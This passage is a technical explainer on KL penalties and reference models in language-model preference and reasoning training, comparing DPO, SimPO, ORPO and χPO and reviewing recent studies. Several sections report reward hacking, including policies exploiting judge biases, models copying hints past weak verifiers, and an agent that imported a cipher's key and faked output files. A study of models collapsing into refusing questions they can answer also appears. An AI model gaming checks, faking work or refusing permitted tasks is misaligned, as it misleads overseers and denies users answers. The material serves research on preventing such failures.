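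With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later. The same thing happened with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the grader and the same β, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the policy kept its HealthBench gains. There was no run at β = 0, so these results don't show how much the penalty contributed, but changing the grader clearly mattered.

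However, a good grader cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the better grader, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for containing something, so the policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

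Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a judge to see which ones a policy would learn to exploit. They trained Qwen3-4B with a KL-regularized objective and added half a point whenever a response had a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy exploited the flaw in six of eight settings. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the bonus for particular words around step 116 and the bonus for self-praise around step 478. Early in training, good responses were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the favored words, so reinforcing good responses also reinforced those words. Good responses were less likely than bad ones to contain self-praise.

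Some newer methods target errors in the reward. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an error is most harmful when it puts a response on the wrong side of its group's average, because GRPO then makes a bad response more likely or a good one less likely. For each response, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's last layer that would move the response across the average, and they give less weight to responses that need only a small change. On summarization and AlpacaFarm, this method had the highest win rate under the gold model in most settings.

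*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion earns a reward every time. With the full rubric, an 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. With about half the criteria removed at each step, it fell 16.4 points. The peaks were close, at 67.5% and 69.8%, so the method would mostly benefit a developer who trains past the peak. The paper gives no KL weight for these runs, so the results don't show what a penalty would have added.

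## Can direct preference methods do without a reference model?

SimPO, a direct alignment method, often beats DPO on benchmarks without using a reference model, which DPO includes in its loss. This is weaker evidence for removing the reference model than it seems, because DPO's reference model only loosely restrains the policy.

### Where the reference enters DPO

DPO starts from the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalized objective, π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x). Solving for the reward gives

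r(x, y) = β·ln( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·ln Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the optimum for some reward, called its implicit reward. Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over all possible responses, but it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels, as Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, show step by step. The loss for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

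L_DPO = −ln σ( β·[ ln(π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)) − ln(π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

The last term stays constant during training, so the reference model contributes one fixed number per pair, which is how much more likely the preferred response was than the rejected one at the start. DPO rewards the policy for exceeding that number.

The smaller β is, the more the policy has to change to fit a given preference. If the implicit rewards of two responses differ by 2 points, the higher-reward response has an 88% chance of being preferred. To produce that difference, the policy must shift the odds between the two responses by a factor of e^(2/β), which is 7.4 at β = 1 and 485 million at β = 0.1.

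### Why β does not fix the KL distance

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the probabilities it assigns to the two responses in each pair. If training halves both probabilities, the loss stays the same, and the freed probability can go to any other response. A KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses would reflect this shift.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, illustrate the problem with three responses. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 45% probability each and C 10%, and the data contain two comparisons between A and B, with one win for each. At every β, the reference minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that gives A and B 0.5% each and C 99%, even though its KL divergence from the reference is 2.2 nats and the data contain no judgments of C. The paper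 proves that in larger problems, too, infinitely many policies can minimize the loss while assigning probability to responses outside the data.

If A had won both comparisons, the loss would keep falling as B's probability approached zero, again at every β. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* explains that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. A finite dataset may not determine that solution.

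Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, first on three demonstrations and then on one preference pair. DPO and two similar methods moved substantial probability to paths outside the data at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The results varied widely between runs, as one would expect if many solutions fit the data equally well.

With real language models, the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses often fall during DPO. This happens partly because developers usually train the reference model on the preferred responses. The average of ln(π/π_ref) over those responses is then roughly −KL(π_ref‖π), which starts at zero and becomes negative as the policy moves away from the reference. The fall isn't necessarily harmful. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, quality first rose as these probabilities fell, and declined only later.

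### Overoptimization with the reference in place

The main experiments in that paper used the Reddit summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues, with 92,000 preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, at seven values of β, for one epoch (one pass through the data). GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with the dataset's on 256 held-out prompts.

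They tested three losses, each a function of m, which is β times the expression in square brackets above. DPO uses −ln σ(m), IPO uses (m − 1)², and SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m). Once m passes 1, IPO pushes it back down toward 1, SLiC stops pushing it, and DPO keeps pushing it up, but more weakly as m grows.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL distance grew, much as they do in RLHF. A smaller β led to a larger final distance, but the distance also kept growing during training. Runs with wide KL budgets (small β) did best after only a quarter of the epoch and got worse as they drifted further, so even a single pass through the data can be too long.

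Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fit the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in √KL fit about equally well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate but don't determine the exact curve.

The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and overoptimized almost immediately. The largest model overoptimized less, and with IPO it showed little or none. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policy size made little difference, but larger reward models delayed overoptimization. In DPO the same network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, which may explain why larger models overoptimized less here.

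Developers can't find the peak from the usual training statistics. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences had a clear relationship with the win rate. Penalizing length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. DPO and SLiC also overoptimized with another model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's dialogue data.

All these runs had a reference model in the loss, so they show that including one does not prevent overoptimization, but not whether leaving it out would have been worse. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) keep the reference model but update it during training.

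### SimPO: a margin and a length correction

*SimPO* (2024) replaces DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

L_SimPO = −ln σ( (β/|y⁺|)·ln π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|)·ln π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is a target margin that is the same for every pair. γ replaces the term that DPO computes from the reference model. β only scales the reward and is no longer tied to a KL penalty.

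Dividing a response's log-probability by its length can partly replace the reference model, because both correct for length. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 100-token response totals −100 and a 200-token response totals −200. DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, which have about the same gap, so the gap mostly cancels. Without either correction, the longer response would score far worse before training began.

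SimPO also ties the training reward more closely to what the model is likely to generate. Suppose the reference model generates the preferred response 1% of the time and the rejected one 5%, and DPO changes these to 2% and 4%. DPO's implicit reward now ranks the preferred response higher, but the model still generates the rejected one twice as often. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that such mismatches are common in DPO, while SimPO's reward ranks responses by their length-normalized likelihood.

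Neither the margin nor the length correction measures drift. Lowering both responses' average log-probability by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so probability can shift to other responses, just as in DPO. The margin increases the separation the loss favors between the two responses. The loss limits drift only because its gradient fades once they are far enough apart. With β = 10 and γ = 5, for example, the gradient is at half strength when the preferred response leads by 0.5 nats per token, or 100 nats over 200 tokens. It is below 1% of full strength at a lead of 1 nat per token.

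How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps. The loss hyperparameters β and γ also matter. *SimPO* reports better results with β as large as 10 in some settings, and *SimPER* (2025) finds that both hyperparameters strongly affect performance and need manual tuning.

### ORPO: a likelihood term

*ORPO* (2024) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage, so there may be no separate fine-tuned model to use as a reference. With p(y) for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, its loss, as *RainbowPO* (2024) writes it, is

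L_ORPO = −ln p(y⁺) − λ·ln σ( ln[p(y⁺)/(1 − p(y⁺))] − ln[p(y⁻)/(1 − p(y⁻))] )

The λ-weighted term compares the odds of the two responses. *ORPO* uses odds because a plain probability ratio would suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model that has not yet adapted to the task. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) points out that ORPO's implicit reward, unlike DPO's, does not come directly from a reinforcement learning objective.

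ORPO's restraint comes from −ln p(y⁺), the supervised loss on the preferred response. Suppose p is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one. Halving both would leave a plain probability ratio unchanged but raise the supervised loss from 0.69 to 1.39. ORPO therefore penalizes the fall in the preferred response's probability that DPO permits. But this term anchors the policy to the preferred responses in the dataset, not to the starting model. If those responses are mediocre, it pulls the policy towards mediocre writing. It also doesn't protect abilities that the dataset never exercises.

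### How the reference-free methods compare

*SimPO* reports that its method consistently outperforms earlier ones without exploiting a bias towards long responses. *ConfPO* (2025) reports significant improvements over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks where a language model judges the responses. It also reports that many other variants, including ORPO, have no consistent advantage over DPO.

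*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compared the methods on two models with 8 billion parameters. On one, SimPO predicted 51.2% of held-out preferences at its best checkpoint and DPO 48.0%, averaged over five seeds. On the other, they scored 49.2% and 49.0%. The paper attributes this to the frozen reference becoming outdated as the policy moves away from it, which matters less when the starting model already fits the preferences well. But random guessing would score 50%, so neither method predicted preferences much better than chance. Rafailov and colleagues' results also give little reason to expect this kind of accuracy to predict writing quality.

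Viano and colleagues got better results than both DPO and SimPO by keeping the reference model and adding a rating gap, which estimates how much better the preferred response is. Their simplest method subtracts a multiple of this gap inside the DPO loss, so the two responses in a pair have to move further apart when the gap is large. Averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it had the highest win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. A number specific to each pair can evidently be useful, and SimPO gives that up by using a constant margin.

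These benchmarks support SimPO as an alternative to DPO, but they don't show that a policy trained without a reference model has kept its other abilities or the diversity of its responses.

### What the data cover

Any method that learns from a fixed dataset depends on coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those the trained policy will produce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure it with the coverage coefficient

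C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ]

They assume that the responses in the data come from the reference policy. C is 1 for the reference itself. For a policy that always gives one particular response, C is 2 if the reference gives that response half the time and 1,000 if the reference gives it once in a thousand tries. C equals one plus the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues used.

Some methods only need data that covers one good policy. The number of comparisons they require grows with that policy's C, and the trained policy then does about as well as the good one. Other methods need data that covers every policy the model could represent. This is infeasible for a language model, because some of those policies produce text that the reference almost never would.

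DPO is in the second group, and so is training on a learned reward with no regularization. In this worst-case sense, the KL term in DPO therefore gives no better kind of guarantee than β = 0.

The reason is that KL grows too slowly to offset the possible error in the learned reward. If that reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference's responses, its mean error on the policy's responses is at most ε·√C. Subtracting β·C from the reward offsets this error, because ε·√C − β·C is at most ε²/(4β) for any policy. But C is at least e^KL, so at a KL of 10 nats the bound on the error is at least 148·ε, while the KL penalty is only 10·β.

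Huang and colleagues construct an example in which this matters. On one prompt, the reference gives a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses once in 2,000 tries. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and everything else has a reward of 0. With 1,000 comparisons on this prompt, about one dataset in seven contains neither rare response, so the learned reward may favor the wrong rare response. On a second prompt, the response that the reference gives half the time has a slightly higher reward than the rest, by 0.05 in this calculation, and the learned reward is correct.

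The table shows the optimal policies for this learned reward under a KL penalty and under the combination of KL and chi-squared penalties that Huang and colleagues propose.

| Penalty | β | Prompt 1: safe response | Prompt 1: wrong rare response | Prompt 2: better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.2 | 91% | 1% | 56% |
| KL | 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 62% |
| KL | 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 73% |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.05 | 99% | 1% | 62% |
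| KL and chi-squared | 0.005 | 95% | 5% | 100% |

With KL alone, a β large enough to contain the mistake on the first prompt prevents the policy from learning much on the second. The combined penalty works for both prompts at β = 0.005.

### χPO: a one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues build the combined penalty into a method called χPO. Where DPO uses ln z, with z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO uses

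φ(z) = z + ln z

χPO also clips the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards. Because of the added z, likely responses don't need a large increase in probability to raise their implicit reward. At β = 0.05, raising a response's implicit reward by 2 points takes a 37-fold increase in its probability under χPO, compared with a factor of e^40, or more than 10^17, under DPO.

The logarithm is necessary because a chi-squared penalty alone can make some probabilities exactly zero, which would break the derivation of the loss. Any positive weight on the logarithm is enough for the guarantee.

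With a suitable β, χPO's expected true reward falls short of any comparison policy π′ by at most a constant times

√( C(π′)·ln(|Π|/δ)/n )

where n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Because this holds for every π′, including the reference, the trained policy should never be much worse than the reference, given enough data.

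The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. Its constant grows as e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward, so it exceeds 22,000 at R = 5. The best β depends on quantities that developers don't know, and choosing β without them makes the bound grow with C instead of √C. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, which can be circular, coverage of a single good policy is not enough for any method.

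They tested χPO on Reddit summarization with Pythia 1B. GPT-4o judged the final checkpoints, and the win rates are averages over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO settings, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO degrades much less at poor settings, though it also lost 8 points between two and four epochs at β = 0.05. Huang and colleagues call these evaluations preliminary, and they cover only one small model. The results still suggest that a stronger tie to the reference model is safer when developers can't tune β or stop training at the right time.

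The KL penalty has a better guarantee if the penalized objective is the goal. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that it is then enough to fit a reward model and use the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective under it, without extra caution about uncertain rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can change any response's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β), so data from the reference model cover every candidate policy. But the required number of comparisons grows roughly as e^(2/β), without limit as β approaches zero.

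### Why adding a supervised loss is not enough

A popular remedy keeps DPO's reference and adds a supervised loss that rewards the policy for keeping the reference's responses likely. It comes from an objective that selects the policy with the best result under the least favorable reward that still fits the data. To get a simple loss, the derivation swaps the order of the two optimizations, finding the worst reward first and then the best policy for it. The swap is valid if the set of possible rewards is convex, meaning that any average of two rewards in the set is also in it. The sets of rewards that neural networks represent generally aren't convex.

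Huang and colleagues prove that the combined loss can fail in their two-prompt example. Neither the data nor the supervised loss can show which rare response is good. The reference gives both rare responses equally often, so policies that favor the wrong one and the right one have the same supervised loss, and changing its weight doesn't help. The shortfall in true reward stays large with a small β, however much data there is, and with a larger β it can shrink as slowly as 1/ln n, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving it can then mean going from 1,000 comparisons to a million. χPO's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it.

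The proof describes a worst case, and a supervised term may still help in ordinary training. The proof doesn't apply directly to ORPO, which uses a different loss, but ORPO's likelihood term also provides no information about responses that nobody has compared.

### Collecting data from the current policy

Developers can improve poor coverage by sampling from the policy during training. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need coverage of every policy, while online methods such as PPO need only partial coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* also proposes HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's own responses. Unlike DPO, HyPO would penalize the policy that gives C 99% of the time in the example with A, B and C. HyPO needs no new labels, but it does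 need the reference model.

New samples alone don't correct a mistaken reward. In the two-prompt example, PPO run to its optimum would produce the same policies as DPO, because both would rely on the same error about the rare response.

New labels can correct this mistake. The policy trained with KL at β = 0.05 gives the wrong rare response 96% of the time on the first prompt. If people labeled another 1,000 comparisons between its own responses, about 83 would compare that response with the safe one, and people would prefer the safe one in about 62% of those. That is usually enough to reveal the mistake. Iterative DPO does this repeatedly, collecting preferences on the current policy's responses and then training on them. Huang and colleagues agree that online feedback reduces overoptimization but note that it is costly and often impractical to collect.

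## Why did reasoning and agent training drop the penalty?

New labels can correct a learned reward, but people have to supply them. When a program can check the outcome, it can easily label every response, however far the policy has moved from the reference. Most recipes that set β = 0 come from this setting, in which developers train models to solve mathematics problems, write code or use tools.

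### Which teams removed it, and why

In the 2026 lecture on regularization, Lambert says that developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty to help the models learn. He says that when training moved to agents, which use tools over many turns, developers returned to regularization, but mainly to keep the policy close to the model that generated the samples. Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no KL penalty and no reference policy.

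Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University removed the penalty when they trained GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, on reasoning tasks. They used GRPO with IcePop, a technique that ignores tokens to which the sampling software and the training software assign very different probabilities. The original IcePop objective had a KL term, which *GLM-5* (2026) says was removed "to accelerate RL improvement", without giving a comparison to a penalized run. The β in the GLM-5 loss, set to 2, is the largest probability mismatch that IcePop allows, not a KL coefficient.

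The tasks in this stage covered mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. Every response earned either 0 or 1, with some scored by judge models rather than rules. In a later stage, the team trained GLM-5 on writing, translation, role-play and other open-ended tasks, using a mix of rules, reward models and language models as judges. *GLM-5* does not specify whether that later stage had a KL penalty, so the paper is a precedent for β = 0 in reasoning but not in preference optimization.

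GLM-5's training also ended with a step that closely resembles the discarded penalty. Training for one goal after another can erode earlier skills, so the final step pulled the model towards checkpoints saved at the end of earlier stages. The model wrote responses, and each token received a reward of ln(π_teacher/π), where the teacher was one of those checkpoints. Averaged over the model's own tokens, this reward is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. The team therefore left out the KL penalty while the model learned new skills, then used a similar one to pull it towards checkpoints that already had those skills.

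The best source for comparing training with and without the penalty is *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a project that Lambert co-authored. *TMAX* trained open models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with up to 64 tool calls per attempt. Training was unstable, and runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe, but the reward was lower overall than in runs without it. The final recipe omits the penalty (β = 0).

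The main text gives no figures for this comparison, which concerns training reward, not performance on an independent test. The choice still makes sense for this team because they evaluated a checkpoint every 100 steps on a separate benchmark and kept the best one. A run that reaches a high reward and then collapses is more useful to them than one that is stable at a lower reward. A team without a trustworthy benchmark might prefer the stable run.

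The penalty was also poorly suited to preventing the collapses. Ivison and colleagues attribute them partly to numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that updates the model. A policy can be close to the reference, and so incur little KL penalty, while the two programs compute different probabilities for its responses. The problem got worse when tasks took more than 10 turns and did not appear in pilot experiments with fewer than five. More precise arithmetic in the last layer, larger groups of responses and a limit on the difference between the two programs' probabilities all helped.

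Not everyone has dropped the penalty. According to Lambert, open-instruct, the open-source training code that Ivison and colleagues extended, still uses a fixed β of 0.05.

### Why the penalty costs more in long responses

GLM-5's developers wanted faster improvement, which doesn't imply that the penalty makes good performance impossible. Under the formula for the optimal policy, a small penalty barely lowers accuracy unless the reference model almost never solves the problem. Even raising the success rate from one in a million to near certainty requires only about 14 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.05, that is a penalty of 0.7, which is less than the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

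Real training moves the policy much further than that, because the model also changes in ways unrelated to correctness. Suppose these changes add an average of 0.01 nats per token. Over a 200-token chat reply, this adds up to 2 nats, a penalty of 0.1 points at β = 0.05. Over a 20,000-token chain of reasoning, it adds up to 200 nats, a penalty of 10 points, which is ten times the reward for a correct answer. GRPO's averaging over the tokens in a response doesn't help, because it divides the reward term by the same length.

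A value of β that is mild for chat can therefore dominate training on long reasoning. A developer could lower β to 0.001, which would reduce the penalty for the same drift to 0.2 points, but the penalty would then barely restrain the policy. Removing it altogether is a small further step for a model that must learn a new way to work through problems.

The choice of training problems is another reason to drop the penalty. GLM-5's developers selected math and science problems that their previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could. Even a small penalty can limit what the model learns on such problems, if practice on easier ones would otherwise have enabled it to solve them.

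### Why a check tolerates drift

The main argument for removing the KL penalty is that policy drift doesn't make a programmed check less accurate in the way it does a learned reward. A reward model tends to make larger errors on responses unlike its training data, whereas a program that compares a final answer with the correct one applies the same rule to every response.

Stated this way, the argument is slightly misleading. A frozen reward model doesn't change during training either, and it gives a particular response the same score at the first step as at the last. Drift changes how often the policy writes the responses that the grader gets wrong. For a check that accepts every correct response,

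share of correct responses = p·(1 − q)

where p is the share of responses that the check accepts and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If no wrong response can pass, q is always zero and accuracy equals the reward at any KL distance. Overoptimization is then impossible. If some wrong responses can pass, q can rise towards 1 during training, and the reward can keep climbing while accuracy falls.

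The safety of setting β = 0 therefore depends on whether wrong responses can pass the check and whether training makes such responses more common, both of which can happen even when the reward is called "verifiable."

### When wrong answers can pass

Flawed checks are common. For a later version of their paper, Ivison and colleagues used a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to audit their 14,601 original training tasks. It classified 76.4% as having too weak a verifier, meaning that an agent could pass without fully completing the task. In another 10.9%, the agent could find the answer or the tests in its working environment. Only 7.7% had no problems. The researchers then used the same model to repair most of the flawed tasks and discarded the rest.

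Training on the original tasks still improved the 9-billion-parameter model, raising its score from 16.1% to 28.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 44.0% to 53.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs from real projects. Both benchmarks have their own checks, so the model could not have gained these points by exploiting the flaws in its training tasks. A weak verifier does little harm if the policy rarely finds its flaws, and doing the work was probably the easiest way to pass many of these tasks.

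A light check of a later model did find two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent was asked to break a cipher and imported the secret key from the cipher's own program, which it described as cheating in its written reasoning. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and filled in the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero because the benchmark's tests caught them.

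*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on a task in which cheating was easy. The model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right, so copying the hint always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% copied hints and 40% responses that the verifier would reject. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the final model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

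Copying and solving earned the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't explain why copying won. Moya and colleagues analyze the competition under idealized training, with exact gradients and very small steps. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct, cheating and rejected responses more likely. The log odds of cheating against answering correctly then change at the rate

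p·(1 − p)·[ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q·‖s_H − s_G‖² ]

The first term in the brackets is positive if the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones favors cheating even more. If it favors correct responses more, the term is negative and holds cheating back. The second term is never negative. It grows with q because reinforcing cheats makes up more of the update when more of the accepted responses are cheats, so an increase in cheating can lead to further increases.

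How much the starting model cheats can decide the outcome. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues started with two-thirds of responses accepted and varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong. With 10% wrong, accuracy and reward improved together. With 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the start. These thresholds are specific to the simulation, because changing the features of the rejected responses changed whether and when accuracy declined.

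### Would the penalty have helped?

In the digit task, the reference model had learned from equal numbers of correct responses and copied hints, which earn the same reward. If it reproduced that mixture on every prompt, the optimal policy under a weak KL penalty would keep the same ratio and answer correctly about half the time. This is only a calculation, because the main experiment compared GRPO with and without a different remedy, not with and without a penalty. It suggests that a working penalty could have prevented most of the collapse but still left a model that copied the hint about half the time.

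As a remedy, Moya and colleagues audited accepted responses for correctness. When an audit exposed a cheat, the update also pushed down the cheat's probability, but they first removed the part of that push that would have changed the overall acceptance rate. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited one in four.

They also prove that no method can guarantee such an improvement from the training data alone. Two tasks can have the same prompts, verifier and starting model, while the correct responses in one are the cheats in the other. Training produces identical logs for both, so any adjustment based on those logs that makes cheating rarer in the first task makes correct answers rarer in the second. This applies to regularization too, since a KL penalty uses the policy, the reference and the reward, none of which contains independent information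 about correctness. Keeping the penalty means assuming that the reference model's answers that pass the verifier are mostly right.

That bet failed in the experiment from *Wrong the Same Way* in which a heavier penalty lowered accuracy. The paper's experiments use a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepts the right answer and one wrong answer. The paper varies how many problems share the same wrong answer while holding the verifier's overall error rate constant.

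When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on the 63 problems where a given wrong answer failed lowered its probability on all of them. When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, no problem lowered its probability. The wrong share then ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs, and in a version with GRPO it rose by 66 percentage points.

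The heavier penalty, with β = 0.3, cut accuracy to 82% in the first of these settings. It restored the base model's share of wrong answers, which alone would limit accuracy to about 87%. The rest of the loss probably comes from problems that the base model rarely solved and that the penalty kept the model from learning. A β of 0.3 is more than ten times the weights that worked best for Ouyang and colleagues, and a lighter penalty would presumably have reduced accuracy less. The model is also tiny, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in its training data instead of letting it discover them.

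The experiment suggests that when repairing a verifier, it matters which errors are removed, not only how many. Two patches removed equally many wrong answers, but accuracy after training was 98.7% with the patch that removed an answer the verifier accepted on every problem, and 90.9% with the patch that removed scattered errors. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. An audit that only counted errors before training would have rated the two patches equally.

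### When the model may decline to answer

Training can also go wrong when the check is accurate, and in one such case the KL penalty is present but has almost no effect. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies a reward meant to discourage made-up answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ, and declining to answer earns 0. Answering has a higher expected reward than declining if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 82% for λ = 4.5. An ideal model would answer the questions it knows and decline the others.

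The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions, mixed so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model's first token had to be a marker for either answering or refusing. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs, and it was still near zero after 8,000 steps. When forced to answer, the model was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

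In the original runs, the pressure to refuse difficult questions spread to the easy ones through shared weights. The researchers identified this cause with a control run in which they removed the reward signal from the difficult questions but kept the KL penalty, and the model continued to answer the easy ones.

The penalty should have pulled the model back, since the reference answered these questions almost every time. To see why it didn't, let v be the log odds of answering, so that the policy answers with probability σ(v), and let v₀ be the reference model's log odds. Then

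d KL/dv = σ(v)·(1 − σ(v))·(v − v₀)

The gradients of the penalty and the reward both contain the factor σ(v)·(1 − σ(v)), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. Suppose the reference model answers 88% of the time and β = 0.05. When the model being trained answers half the time, the penalty pulls v back with a force of 0.025. When it answers once in 10,000 times, the force is 0.00006. The reward gradient that would teach it to answer easy questions again has also shrunk, so it continues to answer almost nothing.

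The total KL penalty for refusing is also small. A policy that never answers is only 2.1 nats from this reference, so its penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.11 points. If the reference is right on half the questions it answers, its average reward at λ = 4.5 is −1.54. Refusing everything therefore scores much better than the reference, where training starts, even after the penalty. The shift to refusing looks like progress on the training curve, because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero.

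Che and colleagues show that the reversed penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), would not fade in this way and would keep the model answering some of the time. They prefer to change the task so that the model answers every question during training and also reports its confidence. The model earns points for being right and for reporting a confidence that matches its accuracy, and developers apply the threshold for declining only at deployment. With this reward, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer at deployment rose from 47% to about 80%.

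GRPO creates another problem with this kind of reward. When only one response in a group of G attempts an answer, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it a normalized score of plus or minus √(G − 1), whatever the value of λ. λ therefore no longer controls the penalty for a wrong answer, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

The live experiments cover one family of models, short trivia questions and a forced choice at the first token. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. Other teams have used such rewards without runaway refusal, but Che and colleagues point out that those teams set λ = 1 and may have had training questions on which answering was worthwhile on average. Under the conditions that produce the collapse, a KL penalty of ordinary strength does not prevent it,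 so a developer gives up little by removing the penalty.

### From checks to preference rewards

The recipes with β = 0 set a precedent for dropping the penalty on tasks where the grader passes few wrong responses and the developer has an independent test for choosing a checkpoint. A reward model trained on human comparisons rarely meets the first condition. Ackermann and colleagues trained on the same mathematics problems with either a rule or a judge grading the responses. Removing the penalty did not harm their larger model when the rule was the grader, but it severely damaged the model when the judge was.

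Learned rewards are also likely to have the more dangerous kind of error, which recurs across prompts. A reward model that overvalues length does so on nearly every prompt, and the same is true of a judge that overvalues self-praise. In the terms of *Wrong the Same Way*, these errors produce wrong answers that pass everywhere, so training on other prompts doesn't make them less likely. An isolated bug in one programming task's tests is less dangerous because the trick that exploits it fails on other tasks, and training on those tasks discourages it.

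The penalty also protects a preference-trained model less than one trained on a 0/1 check. Under a check, an exploit that passes without being correct can at most tie with a correct response, and when they tie, the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference model. A learned reward can score the exploit higher than a good response. If the gap is half a point and β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the exploit's odds against the good response by e^10, or about 22,000. An exploit that the reference model produces once for every 10,000 good responses then becomes about twice as common as the good responses.

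Developers of general-purpose models usually need both kinds of reward, but they can use a different β for each. GLM-5's developers trained reasoning and open-ended abilities in separate stages. A team that follows the same order can set β = 0 while a program checks the answers, then use separate evidence to choose β again when training switches to a reward model.

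## What else does the penalty protect besides reward accuracy?

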